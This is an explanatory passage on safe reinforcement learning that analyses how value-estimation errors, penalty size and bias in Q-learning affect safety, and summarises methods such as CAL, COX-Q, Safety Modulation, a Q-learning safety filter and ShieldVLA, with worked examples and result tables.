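Suppose every learned Q-value is within e of its true value. The best safe action then has a learned value of at least its true value minus e, and no unsafe action has a learned value above the best unsafe one's true value plus e. The greedy action is therefore safe if

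(true value of the best safe action) − (true value of the best unsafe action) > 2e

The left-hand side is the action gap. The condition has to hold in every state the agent visits. In state A of stay-or-dash, staying is worth 10 and dashing is worth 11.4 − 0.81p, where p is the failure penalty.

| Penalty | Value of dashing | Action gap | Errors must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.78 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
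| 20 | −4.8 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| 100 | −69.6 | 79.6 | 39.8 |

With a penalty of 2, the exact table gives a safe policy, but errors of little more than 1 per cent can make the agent dash. With a penalty of 20, the agent stays even if the network is wrong by 7 on both actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors in the same direction cancel; for example, a network that overestimates both actions by 5 still ranks them correctly.

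The error e also builds up over the updates. If each round of training fits its targets to within η everywhere, the error after the next round is at most γe + η, so in the long run e is at most η/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, this is ten times the error of a single fit. At a penalty of 2, each fit would have to be accurate to 0.011. (The single-weight example diverges because its fitting error grows along with w, so no fixed η exists.)

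Continuous actions cause a further problem. Suppose a car earns the most reward just below the highest safe speed, where the true value is 10, and the value drops to −4.8 just above it. A network's output changes continuously with speed, so it can't reproduce the drop. At the boundary it must be wrong by at least 7.4, half the gap, on one side. The condition therefore fails there, and a larger penalty only widens the gap. The designer has to keep the car some distance below the limit instead.

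### Why a larger penalty doesn't always help

A larger penalty widens the action gap but also the range of values the network has to learn. In stay-or-dash, the values run from −p in F to 10 in A. If the error is 1 per cent of this range, a penalty of 2 gives an error of 0.12, which is slightly too large for the guarantee. A penalty of 20 gives an error of 0.30, far below the permitted 7.4.

Beyond that, the benefit levels off. For a very large penalty p and a failure n steps away, the gap is about γⁿp and the range is about p, so the error must be less than γⁿ/2 of the range, and raising the penalty further doesn't relax this limit. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 40 per cent for a failure two steps away, 17 per cent for ten steps and 0.26 per cent for 50.

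Meanwhile the error keeps growing in absolute terms, and the agent may become unable to tell good safe actions from poor ones. The action "coast", from the section on capped values, has a return of 6.5, compared with 10 for staying. To rank them reliably, the network needs errors below 1.75. An error of 1 per cent of the range exceeds this limit once the penalty is above 165. The agent would still avoid F but might coast instead of staying.

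Large penalties can discourage exploration too. A network trained on a severe penalty may also lower its estimates for safe actions that resemble the penalized one. The agent then stops trying them and never collects the data that would correct the estimates. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent with a large penalty for leaving the safe area in a simulated driving task. The agent was safe in every test episode, but its average return was −2.10, while a Lagrangian agent that was just as safe averaged 2.84. In Sootla and colleagues' pendulum task, very large penalties even increased the number of violations.

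### Errors that favour risky actions

Learning errors also tend to make risky actions look better than they are. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5. Taking the maximum therefore overestimates the reward, even though each estimate is right on average.

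The Bellman update passes this bias back to earlier states. If the same bias arises in every state, with new errors each round, the accumulated bias B satisfies B = γ(B + 0.5). It settles at 4.5 for γ = 0.9 and at 49.5 for γ = 0.99.

Cost estimates have the opposite bias. If both actions have a true cost of 10, the lower of the two estimates averages 9.5. An agent that looks for low costs tends to choose actions whose cost it underestimates.

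#### Why a primal-dual method is sensitive to this

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in off-policy Lagrangian methods, which reuse data from earlier policies so that they need less new experience.

Cost estimates have to be more accurate than reward estimates. A reward estimate is useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. In stay-or-dash, suppose the limit is 0.405, the policy's true cost is 0.43 and the estimate is 0.38. Because the estimate is below the limit, the algorithm lowers the multiplier, and the agent dashes more often when it should dash less.

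Wu and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic and compared its cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

Their own algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost networks on the same data from different starting weights. It then replaces the cost estimate with

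average of the estimates + k × (their standard deviation)

Suppose five networks estimate a policy's cost at 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the limit is 25. The average, 24, is within the limit, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 2.83. With k = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 24 + 0.5 × 2.83, or about 25.4, so the multiplier goes up. CAL also uses the augmented Lagrangian described in the previous section to steady the policy. A steadier policy collects more data about its own behaviour, so the networks' estimates get closer together and the safety allowance shrinks.

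Wu and colleagues tested CAL on simulated robots with six training runs per task, and counted costs during training and in separate tests. CAL matched the reward and safety of leading on-policy methods, which use only fresh data, while using far fewer samples and committing fewer violations during training. Setting k = 0 led to many more violations, and on two button-pressing tasks the policy never came within the limit. A very large k reduced the reward.

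The correction works only when the networks disagree. If they all underestimate the same danger, the standard deviation is small and the estimate stays too low. This may have happened early in training on one of the button-pressing tasks, where even the corrected values didn't overestimate the cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely costs occur in that task.

CAL also ran on a live advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. The limit was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best competing method, but it still missed the target in 17.3 per cent of cases, against 19.5 to 23.1 per cent for the other methods.

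### COX-Q

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) corrects the estimates differently and also limits the safety cost of exploring. Each network in its algorithm, COX-Q, predicts a set of possible totals instead of a single average. The algorithm pools the networks' predictions and discards the highest rewards and the lowest costs. If the pooled cost predictions are 0, 0, 2, 4, 10 and 20, discarding the two lowest raises the average from 6 to 9.

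COX-Q's exploration rule starts from a method that shifts each action in the direction that most rapidly increases an optimistic reward estimate. COX-Q caps the shift so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and each unit of shift adds 4, the shift can be at most 0.5. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, COX-Q picks a direction that it estimates will neither raise the cost nor lower the reward. It also shortens its shifts when costs in recent episodes have been too high.

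Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four simulated robots with a speed limit, with ten runs for each robot. Training costs stayed near or below the cost limit, and test costs fell almost to zero. On five navigation tasks, COX-Q at first underestimated the cost and exceeded the limit in both training and testing, though it later met the limit. The new exploration rule made little difference on these tasks. They conclude that when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger problem than careless exploration.

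In the hardest test, a simulated car had to overtake, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction in traffic. The table counts collisions and off-road exits, first in 2,000 test episodes and then during training. ORAC is an earlier method that explores optimistically without controlling the safety cost of that exploration. Here it used the same kind of critic as COX-Q.

| Scenario | COX-Q: test / training | CAL: test / training | ORAC: test / training |
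|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 103 / 1,665 | 193 / 1,544 | 100 / 3,215 |
| Intersection | 14 / 1,123 | 24 / 739 | 19 / 3,589 |
| T-junction | 21 / 1,794 | 36 / 1,675 | 33 / 3,837 |

COX-Q's finished policies were safer than CAL's in all three scenarios, but CAL had fewer accidents during training, so test results alone would rank the two wrongly for a car that learns on real roads. ORAC did slightly better than COX-Q at overtaking but ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes. These figures are weak evidence because each comes from a single training run, and one run in five accounted for nearly all of JointSAC's cost on the hopper.

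Li and colleagues state that their cost control assumes accurate critics and doesn't work reliably early in training, when the critics have little data.

Even an accurate estimate of the average cost would not stop individual runs from exceeding the limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits a separate distribution to the episodes whose cost is above average. It adds a high quantile of that excess to the average and keeps the sum within the limit. The paper reports fewer violations during training than with methods that limit only the average.

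### Multiplying the reward by a safety weight

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, put the cost estimate directly into the reward. They add the cost so far in the episode to the predicted future cost and multiply the reward by a weight that depends on this total:

weight = [ bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1) ] × [ 1 − b^(total − d) ]

With their settings, b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is almost 1 for most totals below the limit. It is 0.67 at a total of 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27.

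This works as intended only if rewards are positive. A reward of −1 at a total of 27 becomes +8, so a task that subtracts reward for moving away from the goal would reward the agent for moving away once the total is over the limit.

Zhang and Guo also worry about overestimating the cost, whereas CAL and COX-Q guard against underestimating it. Zhang and Guo add 0.1 times the squared predicted cost to the critic's training loss, which lowers each prediction to the target divided by 1.1. The next target includes the lowered prediction, so the effect builds up. For a steady cost c per step and their discount factor of 0.99, an exact learner's prediction would settle at c/(1.1 − 0.99), or about 9c, when the true value is 100c. With predictions that low, the cost already incurred would determine most of the weight.

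In tests on six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, the average cost per episode during training ended up close to the limit of 25, and the reward was higher than that of a Lagrangian method with similar costs. Early violations were partly deliberate, because the limit started at 50 and tightened to 25 over the first 50 training rounds. The agent received less reward without this relaxed start.

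### A safety filter with a tuned threshold

Sue and colleagues keep the task reward and the safety signal apart. One Q-function learns the task and another learns only safety. The safety reward is between 0 and 1 while the agent is safe, and entering the unsafe region at time t has a penalty of

1/(γᵗ × (1 − γ))

The factor γᵗ cancels the discount, so a late failure incurs the full penalty. This penalty outweighs all earlier safety rewards, which makes the exact safety value positive in the viability kernel and negative outside it. The filter uses the task policy's action if that action's safety value is above zero, and otherwise uses the action with the highest safety value. Sue and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the agent never leaves the kernel.

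Cancelling the discount makes the penalty grow with time. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 at the start grows to about 2.3 million after 1,000 steps, which is a very wide range for a network to learn. Sue and colleagues limit episode length to keep the penalty bounded.

In practice they also had to raise the threshold. They chose 67.38 after a search in the simulated driving task, and needed 90 on a real robot. If every estimated safety value is within e of its true value, a threshold of e is enough to make every accepted action safe. But the fallback, which takes the action with the highest estimate, is guaranteed to be safe only if the best true value in that state is above 2e, so the guarantee fails near the edge of the kernel.

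In the driving task, the filtered agent was safe in all test episodes over ten runs and had an average return of 7.08, the highest among the methods that were always safe. An agent without any safety measures earned 46.38 but was safe in fewer than 2 per cent of episodes. The real robot, a soft silicone limb, stayed within its limit of 30 degrees from vertical, although the simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees. Sue and colleagues counted violations only after training, and the safety critic learned partly from episodes that ended in the unsafe region.

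### ShieldVLA

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) fine-tunes such models with a safety critic that uses the discounted worst-margin update from the section on safe actions. That update is a contraction, but as the paper notes, this gives a unique solution only when the values are stored in a table.

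The critic determines which signal each training step uses. Where it rates the policy's action as safe, the policy learns from the task reward alone. Elsewhere, training uses only the safety value and adjusts the action to raise it. After training, the policy runs without a filter.

The critic needs a safety margin for every image, but no sensor provides one. Tayal and Nambi have a separate vision-language model score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They convert the weighted total of these scores into a margin, using a formula fitted to labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe.

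The comparison of ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, a Lagrangian method, used 200 test episodes per task. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.32 / 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
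| Household navigation | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on every task, but its best success rate was only 0.68. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent. From the figures in the table, we get 55 per cent if we add up the costs, or 47 per cent if each task counts equally. Tayal and Nambi also describe the cost on the simple car task as zero, although it is 1.3 in their own results.

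Another test on the wheeled robot used the same kind of critic but turned its output into a Lagrangian penalty. The success rate fell from 0.54 to 0.33 and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80, so the way of combining reward and safety mattered as well as the critic. When Tayal and Nambi changed the labels from image scores to a simple collision signal, the robot's cost fell to 2.80, but its success rate also fell, to 0.31.

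All these costs were measured in tests after training, and all five tasks were simulated. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the critic needs enough experience near the boundary of the safe set, but they don't report how many violations occurred while that experience was being collected.
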